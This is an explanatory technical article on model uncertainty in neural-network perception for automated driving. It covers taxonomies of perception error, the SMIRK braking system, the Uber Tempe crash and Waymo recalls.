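# Model uncertainty in automotive perception: why a trained network's decisions in operation are hard to predict from training

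## How a car learns to perceive, and why accuracy is not enough

An automated vehicle uses a perception system to detect what is around it. The system consists of sensors, such as cameras and radar, and algorithms that turn the scene into a description for the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's next move. Neural networks now do much of this work. They are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training on examples instead of writing rules. Engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know exactly what a network has learned, or what it will decide about a scene that was not in its training examples. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, call this model uncertainty and list it as one of seven sources of perception error, along with others such as weak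 sensors and wrong labels.

### From recorded images to a fixed network

SMIRK is a small, openly published system built around such a network. It brakes automatically for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) document its development from the first requirements to the tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and warn against using it in a real vehicle.

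The requirements include an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that engineers design an automated driving system to handle. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to clear daylight on single-lane country roads with clear markings, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

To collect images, the team parked a simulated car and had figures move in front of it. Eight human figures, including a child and a construction worker, each went through 616 scenarios that differed in walking speed, direction and position, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cones and similar shapes, for which the car should not brake.

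Every image also needs a label, the answer the network should learn to give. For SMIRK, the label consists of the class "pedestrian" and a bounding box, a rectangle around the figure. The simulator produces the labels automatically because its files already contain each figure's position. Recordings from real roads are usually labelled by people, who have to interpret what they see and sometimes disagree or make mistakes.

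Borg and colleagues then separated the images by figure. The only people in the training set, the examples from which the network learns, are three adults. Developers keep a test set of labelled examples out of training so that they can check the network on new images. SMIRK has two test sets. One shows two other adults and is for the developers' own checks. The other went to engineers who had no part in building the model. It contains a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker, so no images of a child are used before the final test.

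The network is YOLOv5s, a standard design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how an image becomes an output. The weights begin as random values, and training changes them in small steps. At each step, the network processes eight images, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and stochastic gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss on those eight images, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. SMIRK's training went through the whole training set ten times. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and usually the order of the images. Training on the same data with a different seed generally leads to different final weights.

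For each box it proposes, the network also outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the strength of the evidence it computes for a pedestrian. The developers choose a threshold score above which the system treats the box as a pedestrian. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. Borg and colleagues used 27,843 images held back from training to choose a threshold of 0.448, which kept false detections within their limit of one per thousand images. This procedure does not check whether boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, are correct 80% of the time, so it does not make the score a probability of being right.

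Learning ends at that point. The model is a file of about 14 megabytes, and in operation the car only runs it. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the network. If the network detects a pedestrian and the result passes some further plausibility checks, the car brakes. The network does not learn while driving, as Czarnecki and Salay also explicitly assume. Its weights stay the same, so it would misread the same image again. Only the developers can change that, by training and releasing another network.

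### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay describe perception with a triangle whose corners are the real situation on the road, the sensor data, and a conceptual description of the situation in the categories and attributes that matter for driving. Their example of a concept is the pedestrian, defined as a person within the road who is neither riding nor sitting in a vehicle, and who has a pose, a state of motion and an activity. Light or radar echoes first carry information from the scene to the sensors, and algorithms then interpret the sensor data to produce the description.

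Czarnecki's slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give an example of a perception error. A pedestrian is standing still, at speed zero, but the perception system reports a pedestrian walking, at speed 0.1. The planner receives only this report and has no access to the true state. The most the perception system can justifiably report is a set of credible states, including both standing and walking, with some indication of how credible each one is. Perceptual uncertainty is the limited knowledge of the scene's true state that remains after perception.

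A trained network involves two versions of the triangle, one in development and one in operation. In development, engineers choose situations to represent the concept, which can only be a small part of all that could occur. They record sensor data, have people label it, and train and test the network on the labelled data. In operation, the sensors record the situations the vehicle encounters, and the network computes an estimate of the state. The network links the two triangles, but only the development triangle has labels. Developers can therefore compare the network's output with a reference answer, while a car in traffic has no such answer available.

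The situations in the two triangles may also differ. Distribution shift occurs when the statistics of the training or test data differ from those of the inputs in operation. Unfamiliar weather can cause it, as can a camera mounted at a slightly different angle from the one that recorded the training images. It can occur even within the ODD. For instance, SMIRK's ODD includes children, but its training set contains none.

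### What test-set accuracy leaves out

Developers commonly sum up test results in one figure, the share of correct outputs. Deciding what counts as correct takes some judgement. Borg and colleagues measure how well a predicted box matches the labelled box by intersection over union, which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. They accept a detection if this ratio is at least 0.5. Two of their sample predictions reach only 0.3 and 0.4 and so count as errors, although the network had found the pedestrian and braking would have been the right response to a person on a collision course. In one of the two, a single stray pixel had probably enlarged the labelled box.

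The figure depends just as much on which images are in the test set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set with nine daytime pedestrians for every one at night, it misses 2.8%. The same detector misses 6% on roads where half the pedestrians appear at night.

A more basic difficulty underlies both points. Accuracy means closeness to the true state, and on the road nobody supplies the true state. Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, have long had the same trouble with lengths and voltages, so Czarnecki and Salay borrow from them. The standard reference is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of international scientific and standards organisations. Czarnecki and Salay point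 out that in the GUM, accuracy is only a qualitative concept, because the true value is generally unknown and unknowable. Uncertainty, however, can be quantified as the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity, given the observations and whatever else one knows.

JCGM distinguishes uncertainty from error. A result can happen to be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty, because nobody can know that it is close. Likewise, a detector can label one difficult image correctly and still have a large uncertainty.

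Under JCGM's rules, a full report of uncertainty lists every component and states how the evaluator arrived at each. The evaluator calculates some components statistically from repeated observations and bases others on judgement, earlier data or general knowledge of the equipment. Possible sources of uncertainty include an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured, samples that do not represent it, and approximations in the method. How much detail the definition needs depends on the purpose. For example, the definition of a one-metre steel bar's length has to specify temperature and pressure if the bar is measured to the nearest micrometre, but not if it is measured to the nearest millimetre.

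Czarnecki and Salay want the same discipline for every perception task. Test-set accuracy is then one piece of evidence about performance on the road, which an engineer has to weigh together with the quality of the test set, how well it represents operating conditions, and the other sources of uncertainty.

Czarnecki and Salay adopt metrology's practice of listing sources of uncertainty more than its method of calculating their combined effect. Metrologists express each component as a standard deviation and combine them all into one figure, the square root of a weighted sum of variances and covariances. Czarnecki and Salay offer no such formula for perception and leave measuring the sources and their effects to later work. JCGM also acknowledges in the GUM that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the evaluation of uncertainty but still contributes to the error. This matters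 a great deal for neural networks, whose systematic mistakes may well stay hidden until an image triggers them.

### Putting a number on a class label

SMIRK is required to locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm. Position is a quantity, which the GUM covers, but the class "pedestrian" is what metrologists call a nominal property, meaning that it has no magnitude. For classes with no natural order, an average or a standard deviation makes no sense. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that neither the GUM nor its companion, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), covers the evaluation of uncertainty for nominal properties. The closest case in the GUM documents is a pass-or-fail decision, such as whether the mercury in a water sample is below a limit. That decision follows a fixed rule,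 not a trained one, so the method for it doesn't include uncertainty from training.

Bilson and colleagues, who work mostly at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, propose to start from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to all the possible classes. It is less clear which single number should then express the uncertainty, and metrologists had not agreed on how to express this kind of uncertainty when Bilson and colleagues wrote. Suppose a classifier gives one image 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.4 for cyclist and 0 for car, and another image 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The confidence, here the largest of the three probabilities, is 0.6 for both images. Wilcox's variation ratio, one of the candidates they review, depends only on that largest value and the number of classes, and is also 0.6 for both. Normalised entropy uses all the probabilities. Its formula is −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ, where pₖ is the probability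 of class k and K is the number of classes, and it gives 0.61 for the first image and 0.86 for the second. All these statistics are calculated from the classifier's probabilities, so they are misleading if the probabilities are.

The official vocabulary of metrology is only now beginning to cover uncertainty in classification. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties, which are properties without magnitude. It includes an entry for "examination uncertainty", where examination is the counterpart of measurement for such properties. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that the committee's two working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, so the draft kept the old one. They also record that the group responsible for the GUM concluded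 from a November 2025 workshop on artificial intelligence, among other things, that uncertainty matters in classification by AI. Engineers do not yet have a settled procedure for stating how far to trust a label such as "pedestrian".

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A perception network can give a wrong output even when nothing has broken. A fault is a breakdown, such as a failed camera or a loose cable. In a functional insufficiency, every part works as built, but the output is still wrong because the system's specification or performance falls short. For example, Borg and colleagues wrote SMIRK's requirements for upright pedestrians only, so the car may fail to brake for someone lying on the road even though the system has no fault. Separate ISO standards cover faults and functional insufficiencies. Model uncertainty belongs with functional insufficiency, because a network that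 misses a pedestrian may be running exactly the weights its developers released, with no defective part in the car.

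## Model uncertainty among seven sources of perception error

A car with no defective part can miss a pedestrian for many reasons, only some of which lie in the network. Czarnecki and Salay sort these reasons into seven factors. For example, the person may be standing behind a van, the camera's resolution may be too low to show anyone at that distance, or the people who labelled the training images may have disagreed about who counts as a pedestrian.

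The demands on perception leave little room for error from any of these sources. Czarnecki's slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, which build on the paper, give a sample requirement for pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres. The system must detect them within half a second and locate them to within half a metre, with at most a one-in-a-billion probability of missing them.

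### Concept, coverage and labels

Engineers first have to define what the network should find. Conceptual uncertainty exists when people can interpret that definition differently. Czarnecki gives the example of deciding whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Developers can assess this uncertainty by asking experts to review the definition, or by giving the same images to several labellers and counting how often their labels differ. A shared catalogue of road users and their attributes, called an ontology, helps reduce it.

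Scenario coverage in development is how well the training and test situations cover the concept and the ODD. For pedestrians this means a range of poses, clothing, lighting and occlusion (how much of the person something else hides). Czarnecki and Salay propose that labellers note such features for every image, so that developers can count how often each one occurs and collect more examples of the rare ones. Counting works only for features that somebody thought to list, so developers also have to test and collect data on real roads to find situations that nobody thought of. Czarnecki also wants borderline examples, both of pedestrians and of things that are not pedestrians, and leaves open how much data is enough.

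Labelling uncertainty is doubt about whether the labels are right. Labellers may disagree because the concept is unclear or the image does not show enough, and sometimes they make mistakes. Even when they all see a pedestrian, they may draw the bounding box in different places, especially in three dimensions. The usual measure is the rate of disagreement, and Czarnecki notes that a reliable label may need up to six independent votes. The same rate is used to measure conceptual uncertainty, so developers cannot tell from a high rate alone whether to rewrite the definition or retrain the labellers.

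### Scene, sensors and a changed environment

Situation uncertainty comes from the scene, whose layout may hide part of what the car needs to know and so allow more than one interpretation. For example, the car's sensors receive little information about a distant pedestrian at dusk who is half hidden by a parked van. Developers can't measure the missing information directly, so they use substitutes such as distance, lighting, clutter and how much of the person is hidden. They then test how accuracy and confidence change as these conditions get worse.

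Sensor properties limit how much of the available information the car records. They include the sensor's type, range, resolution, noise, calibration and position on the vehicle. A camera with too few pixels may show a distant pedestrian as a smudge. Engineers have established methods for choosing sensors, but they can't use these to predict how a trained network will react to noise or a speck on the lens. Czarnecki and Salay therefore ask for sensitivity studies, in which engineers vary one property at a time and record how the perception result changes.

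Operational domain uncertainty is doubt about whether training adequately reflected the situations the car encounters and the sensors it uses in operation. Czarnecki's examples are a new pedestrian pose, a miscalibrated camera, and flies splattered on a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The slides describe this factor as a mismatch between development and operation in scenario coverage, situation uncertainty or sensor properties.

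The proposed measure of the factor is the share of inputs during driving that a novelty detector marks as novel. One version of the detector uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error marks an input as novel. The measure shows how often the car encounters something unlike its training data, rather than how often its perception is wrong.

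### What the network learned and what it will decide

The remaining factor, sixth in the original numbering, is model uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay define it as uncertainty about "what the model has learned in training" and about "what decisions it will make in operation". An engineer can know much about one of these and little about the other.

Engineers cannot simply read the rule that a network follows from its weights. Czarnecki shows a network that classified a picture as a passenger car. LIME, an explanation method that finds the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification, revealed that one of those parts was a tree. A pedestrian detector might likewise treat the stripes of a crossing as evidence for a pedestrian. It would then do well on test images from crossings, so its developers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

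The second half concerns the network's outputs on particular inputs. Developers can run the network on any image they have and see its output, but they cannot do this for images that cars have not yet recorded. Small changes in the input can change the output substantially. For example, Czarnecki includes a case in which stickers on a road sign made a classifier mistake it for a speed sign.

Knowing the rule a network has learned would help engineers predict its decisions, but knowing only part of the rule may not help much. Engineers who establish that a detector responds strongly to moving legs still do not know whether it will detect a person in a floor-length coat, because that depends on what else the detector responds to and how strongly.

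The two halves also require different evidence. Explanation methods such as LIME provide evidence of what the network learned, while robustness measures, which estimate how far an input must change before the output changes, provide evidence of what it will decide. For a run-time measure, Czarnecki and Salay suggest confidence estimates from Bayesian deep learning, which treats the network's weights as uncertain. They would treat a low-confidence pedestrian detection as a sign of a possible weakness, which developers would diagnose and then correct with more data or a different type of model.

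Model uncertainty depends on the model class, the model's capacity, the training data and the training procedure. The model class is the family of functions that training selects from; for SMIRK it is the YOLOv5s design. Capacity is the complexity of the functions that a model can represent, and it tends to grow with the number of weights. The training data includes the labels, so labelling mistakes can affect the network too. The training procedure includes the step size, the number of passes through the data and the random seed. If a team changes any of these, it will generally get a different network and has to find out again what that network learned.

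Scenario coverage affects driving largely through model uncertainty. Developers select situations, training on them sets the network's weights, and the weights determine what the network reports on the road. Czarnecki and Salay write that perceptual uncertainty is "reduced" when the development data misses relevant situations or contains too few of them. They must have meant "increased", because missing examples cannot make the true state of a scene better known, and they recommend more training data to correct weaknesses in the model.

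In SMIRK, for example, the training images show only adults, so the network could fit them by responding to human shape in general or only to human shape at adult height. Coverage also matters in testing. Without the child in SMIRK's final test set, the network would have been the same, but its developers would have known less about it.

The concept, scenario coverage and labels are development factors, fixed for a given network once training and testing end. Czarnecki and Salay want engineers to keep assessing the other four factors in operation, because scenes, sensors and surroundings change and the network must make a new decision for each new input.

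### Five cases at the boundaries

The definitions look distinct on paper. Constructed cases show where they hold and where they run into each other.

A network may fail to detect an adult crossing an empty road in daylight, even though the training set contains thousands of such scenes with correct labels and the camera works as it did in development. The concept, the coverage, the view, the sensor and the labels all seem to be in order, which leaves model uncertainty. This diagnosis rests on elimination and holds only until someone finds the trigger. If engineers later discover that the network fails on jackets with a certain checked pattern, they can describe the same failure as a gap in coverage, since the training set had no such jackets. Which description they choose depends on whether they had listed clothing patterns as a feature in advance, so the border between coverage and model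 uncertainty depends partly on how finely engineers describe their data.

Suppose a street performer on stilts steps into the road and the network correctly reports a pedestrian, although the training set contains nothing similar. There was no perception error, but there was still operational domain uncertainty, because training had not reflected the situation, and model uncertainty, because nobody could have known beforehand what the network would decide. The case illustrates JCGM's distinction between error and uncertainty. The correct result shows engineers what the network outputs for that one image, but it is only weak evidence about the next performer. A novelty detector would probably have correctly flagged the situation as novel, but the car would have been wrong to treat that alarm as a sign of a mistake.

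Czarnecki and Salay use misaligned sensors as an example of operational domain uncertainty, although sensor properties include calibration and placement. The classification depends on whether the training images had the same misalignment. If the recording car and every car in the fleet have a camera with the same two-degree tilt, the tilt is a sensor property. It may cut off part of the view, but the network was trained on images with that tilt. If one car's camera has slipped by two degrees since it left the factory, its images no longer match those used in training, and the tilt falls under operational domain uncertainty. Whether the network can handle the tilted images is a matter of model uncertainty. Engineers can examine the two uncertainties separately, by monitoring the camera's angle in operation for the first and testing the network on tilted images for the second.

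When a network misses a child half hidden behind a parked car, the classification of the error depends on what the image still shows. If only a few pixels of hair are visible and a careful person looking at the same image could not find the child either, the error belongs to situation uncertainty, perhaps together with sensor properties, since a sharper camera or a higher mounting point might have shown more. If a person would recognise the child at once from the head and one shoulder, the image held enough information and the network failed to use it. The reason may be a shortage of half-hidden children in the training set or something else about what the network learned, and a single missed detection is not enough to tell which. Developers could add such images and retrain, but retraining also changes other things about the network, so even an improvement would not conclusively prove that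 the shortage was the cause.

In the last case, the written labelling rule never covered people pushing bicycles. Czarnecki and Salay's own definition of a pedestrian does include them, since it excludes only riders and people in vehicles. But a rule that mentioned only "people on foot" and "people with bicycles" would leave their category unclear. This omission begins as conceptual uncertainty and then affects three other sources of error. Collectors would not know whether to look for such people, so coverage would suffer. Some labellers would choose "pedestrian" and others "cyclist", which would raise labelling uncertainty. The network would then train on contradictory labels, which would raise model uncertainty.

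The proposed measure, the rate of disagreement among labellers, may miss a flaw in the rule. If all the labellers happen to make the same guess, the rate is zero and the rule looks sound.

The seven factors therefore work better as a checklist of causes than as categories for sorting failures, and engineers cannot estimate each one separately and add up the results. Later users of the list have regrouped the factors. For example, *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) treats both scenario coverage and operational domain uncertainty as forms of shift between datasets.

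### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the system's records to reconstruct how the software classified her from moment to moment.

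The system combined lidar, radar and cameras and could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions recorded so far. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the tracking history. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

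| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
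| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the evidence for the most important fact, that she was moving steadily from left to right.

Of the seven factors, sensor trouble is an unlikely explanation, because technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier and the system reported no sensor failure on the trip. The scene was harder to perceive than a daylight one, and she appears in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. But radar and lidar do not need daylight, and they had detected her more than five seconds before impact.

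A later simulation supports this. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. By Uber's account, the newer version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. The recorded data therefore held enough information to classify her correctly, so neither the darkness nor the sensors can fully explain the original error. The test is weaker evidence about the new software in general, since Uber ran it on a crash it already knew about.

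Operational domain uncertainty is harder to judge. Uber's rules allowed testing at night and at speeds up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But that count does not show how often the cars had encountered a person walking a bicycle across the road there.

The public record does not show whether the other factors contributed. The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not describe the training data, the labelling instructions or how the classifier learned. Conceptual uncertainty, scenario coverage, labelling uncertainty and model uncertainty therefore all remain possible, and the report gives no basis for distinguishing between them. A woman walking beside a bicycle is very close to the constructed case of the incomplete labelling rule, and the system's classification did settle on "bicycle" for a time, but this does not establish that the labels or training images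 failed to cover people like her.

NTSB attributes both the wrong classifications and the wrong path predictions to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This gap in the specification explains the predictions better than the classifications. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing path from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. So it could in principle recognise a pedestrian there, and NTSB doesn't explain why the lack of a crosswalk would make it classify one as a vehicle or a bicycle.

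The rule that discarded the tracking history falls outside the seven factors. Czarnecki and Salay count tracking as part of perception, but their factors describe what can go wrong with a trained model, and the system's design caused the loss of the history. After the crash, Uber changed the rule so that a new classification no longer erases earlier positions.

The system's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds was mainly a matter of planning. Once the system detected a collision course, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

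With earlier recognition, the car could have stopped in time despite those limits. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still about 74 metres away. At 45 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. The car therefore lost most of the available time to the perception failure and the rest to the planning rules.

NTSB instead gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed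 to below 10 mph in the other three. NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly. Engineers can expect failures of a general kind without knowing which scene will trigger one, and Uber relied mainly on the operator, who was looking down, to protect against those it could not foresee.

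### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Public records of more recent failures usually contain much less detail. In 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

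The form's field for the cause is blank, but in the description of the defect, Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" to failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure.

The events behind the recall differ in how clearly they point to perception. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. This points to a perception error but does not identify the factor behind it: signs of that type may have been rare in the training data, something may have partly hidden them, or the network may have misread an ordinary sign. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They may have failed to make sense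 of the cones, or they may have detected every cone and driven between them to avoid something they ranked as more dangerous. Waymo again joins these two explanations with "and/or".

As a remedy, Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and made more remote assistance available. Because perception, planning and operations all changed at once, even a complete success would not have shown which of them had been at fault.

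It was not a complete success. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, with the remedy still in development. That recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways for now. Neither article identifies a mechanism, so the new incidents may or may not have the same cause as those in the spring.

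Other Waymo recall filings are more specific. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in April 2026 an empty car detected potentially impassable water on a flooded road but drove on at reduced speed, so the error was in its response rather than its perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. New software had changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users, and the system wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Neither failure began with a missed object, so model uncertainty in a detector would not explain them.

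Perception played a part in the collision that led Waymo to file NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), in which one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Such a collision required four conditions at once: the map lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Waymo does not explain how the system produces a damage score, so the low value could reflect training, labels or a setting that an engineer chose. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with chains and gates, Waymo again does not specify whether the problem was in how the system detected the object or in how it responded.

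To trace any of these perception failures to one of the seven factors, an outside engineer would need the sensor recordings, the network's outputs at each moment, and a description of the training set's contents, none of which the recall forms include.

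## How other classifications divide the same uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay order their seven factors from the definition of a concept to a decision on the road. Other researchers group the same uncertainty by the kind of ignorance behind it, the conditions in which a network runs, or the part of a safety argument it weakens. Model uncertainty has a different place in each scheme, and some researchers use the term to mean something else.

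### Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, Bosch, 2020) treats uncertainty as a shortcoming in the models that vehicle developers use. In the paper, a model is any description that developers rely on to draw conclusions about the car and its surroundings, such as a set of equations or a failure analysis.

An imaginary universe with only two planets illustrates three kinds of shortcoming. Newton's laws describe the orbits exactly. An observer could also record the planets' positions many times and work out how often each planet is in each region of space.

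Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness within a given model. An observer who knows only how often a planet is in each position cannot tell where it is now, although someone using Newton's laws could. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the developers are aware of. For example, a limited number of observations gives only approximate frequencies, which further observations improve. A Newtonian model also has epistemic uncertainty if it treats the planets as points, because real planets are uneven lumps. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, such as a third planet. Its pull would make both the frequency model and the Newtonian model wrong, and the observer would have to rebuild them. Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest judging by how surprising new behaviour is.

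The automotive example is a camera with a classifier whose developers planned only for cars and pedestrians. A Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities, connects the true object with the classifier's output. The developers expect 60% of objects to be cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% something they have not thought of. This distribution expresses aleatoric uncertainty, and the 10% represents ontological uncertainty.

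For a true pedestrian, the developers assign a probability of 0.9 to the output "pedestrian", 0.005 to "car" and 0.045 to no detection. The remaining 0.05 goes to "car/pedestrian", which the classifier never outputs and which represents the developers' epistemic uncertainty about its performance. For an unknown object, they assign 0.7 to no detection and 0.2 to "car/pedestrian", which add up to only 0.9, presumably by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 63% that an undetected object is of an unknown kind, or 66% if the missing 0.1 belongs to no detection. Unknown objects would thus make up a tenth of all objects but most of the missed ones. This result depends heavily on the one-tenth share, which is a guess about objects nobody has listed.

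Model uncertainty can be epistemic or ontological in this scheme. If developers know they have tested the network on too few half-hidden pedestrians to predict its decisions, the uncertainty is epistemic. It is ontological if the network reacts to a jacket pattern that nobody has considered, and developers may never discover this reaction by running more tests of the situations they already test.

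### Layers around a trained model

Kläs and Vollmer sort uncertainty by the conditions in which a trained model runs. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes their scheme as an onion with three layers.

The core is model fit, the uncertainty from the limits of the learned model. Developers measure it by the model's error rate. The next layer, data quality, is the additional uncertainty from poor input, such as a blurred or badly lit image. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is running in the setting its developers intended.

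Suppose a traffic-sign reader misreads 1% of clear test images and 4% of foggy ones (these numbers are invented). Model fit then accounts for one percentage point of the error in fog, and data quality for the other three. If the intended scope is German signs seen from passenger cars in 2016, as in Kläs's example, neither error rate applies on a road in the United States. A car can also leave the scope while staying in Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

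Kläs gives a practical reason to treat data quality separately. The fact that an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise the object in it, so training tends to discard that information. But a second model could use it to estimate how likely the network is to be wrong.

Model fit is the closest match to model uncertainty, but it is an error rate. Developers may know quite precisely that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear images without knowing which pedestrians it will miss. Czarnecki and Salay count that ignorance as part of model uncertainty. The onion model has no layer for it, because knowing better where the errors fall would not change their overall rate.

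### Doubt about the safety argument

In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) identify three sources of difficulty in arguing convincingly that a trained system is safe. The first is the input space and task, because both the world and the model's job in it are complex. The second is the training and test data, which may be inaccurate or incomplete. The third is the machine-learning model, whose architecture and number of parameters make its performance hard to predict.

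All three lead to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the safety argument is complete and valid. The people who make or review the argument can have little confidence in it even if the network would perform well.

One classification grades this uncertainty on four levels, taken from Dow. The lowest is randomness in the world, and the next is limited confidence in a measured probability. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure that produces the results. A team might measure how well a pedestrian detector withstands sensor noise to within a narrow confidence interval, which settles the two lower levels, but still not know whether that kind of noise has much to do with failures on the road.

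Burton and Herd's example of a pedestrian detector also shows that developers can reduce uncertainty without improving the network. When developers can't fully define what counts as a pedestrian, Burton and Herd suggest a simpler requirement to detect all obstacles, human or not. This makes the task clearer, but the network still has to perform it.

This scheme splits model uncertainty into the network's unpredictable performance, which it attributes to the model, and the engineers' inability to vouch for that performance, which it classes as assurance uncertainty.

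### Parameters and model class

Statisticians divide prediction error in a way that is older than deep learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, relate it to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For a given input x, let Y be the true value and ŷ the trained model's prediction. The expected squared error is then

E[(Y − ŷ)²] = Var(Y|x) + Var(ŷ|x) + bias².

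The first term is aleatoric and measures how much the true values vary among cases with the same input. The second is how much the prediction would vary if the team trained on different samples of data, which statisticians call estimation uncertainty. The bias is the gap between the average of all those predictions and the true average. It arises when the model class does not contain the right function. Gruber and colleagues call the bias "model uncertainty", but Czarnecki and Salay use that term much more broadly, so "model-class uncertainty" is less ambiguous.

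Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of the bounding box. Tall and short people at different distances can fill boxes of the same height, which contributes 4 square metres of variance. Differences between training samples contribute 1 more. The team has fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, and at this box height the line is off by 2 metres. The square of this bias adds another 4. The total is 9 square metres, for a typical error of 3 metres. More data of the same kind can remove the 1 that comes from training samples, and fitting a curve can remove the 4 that comes from bias. To reduce the variance that comes from people's heights, the team would need another input, such as radar.

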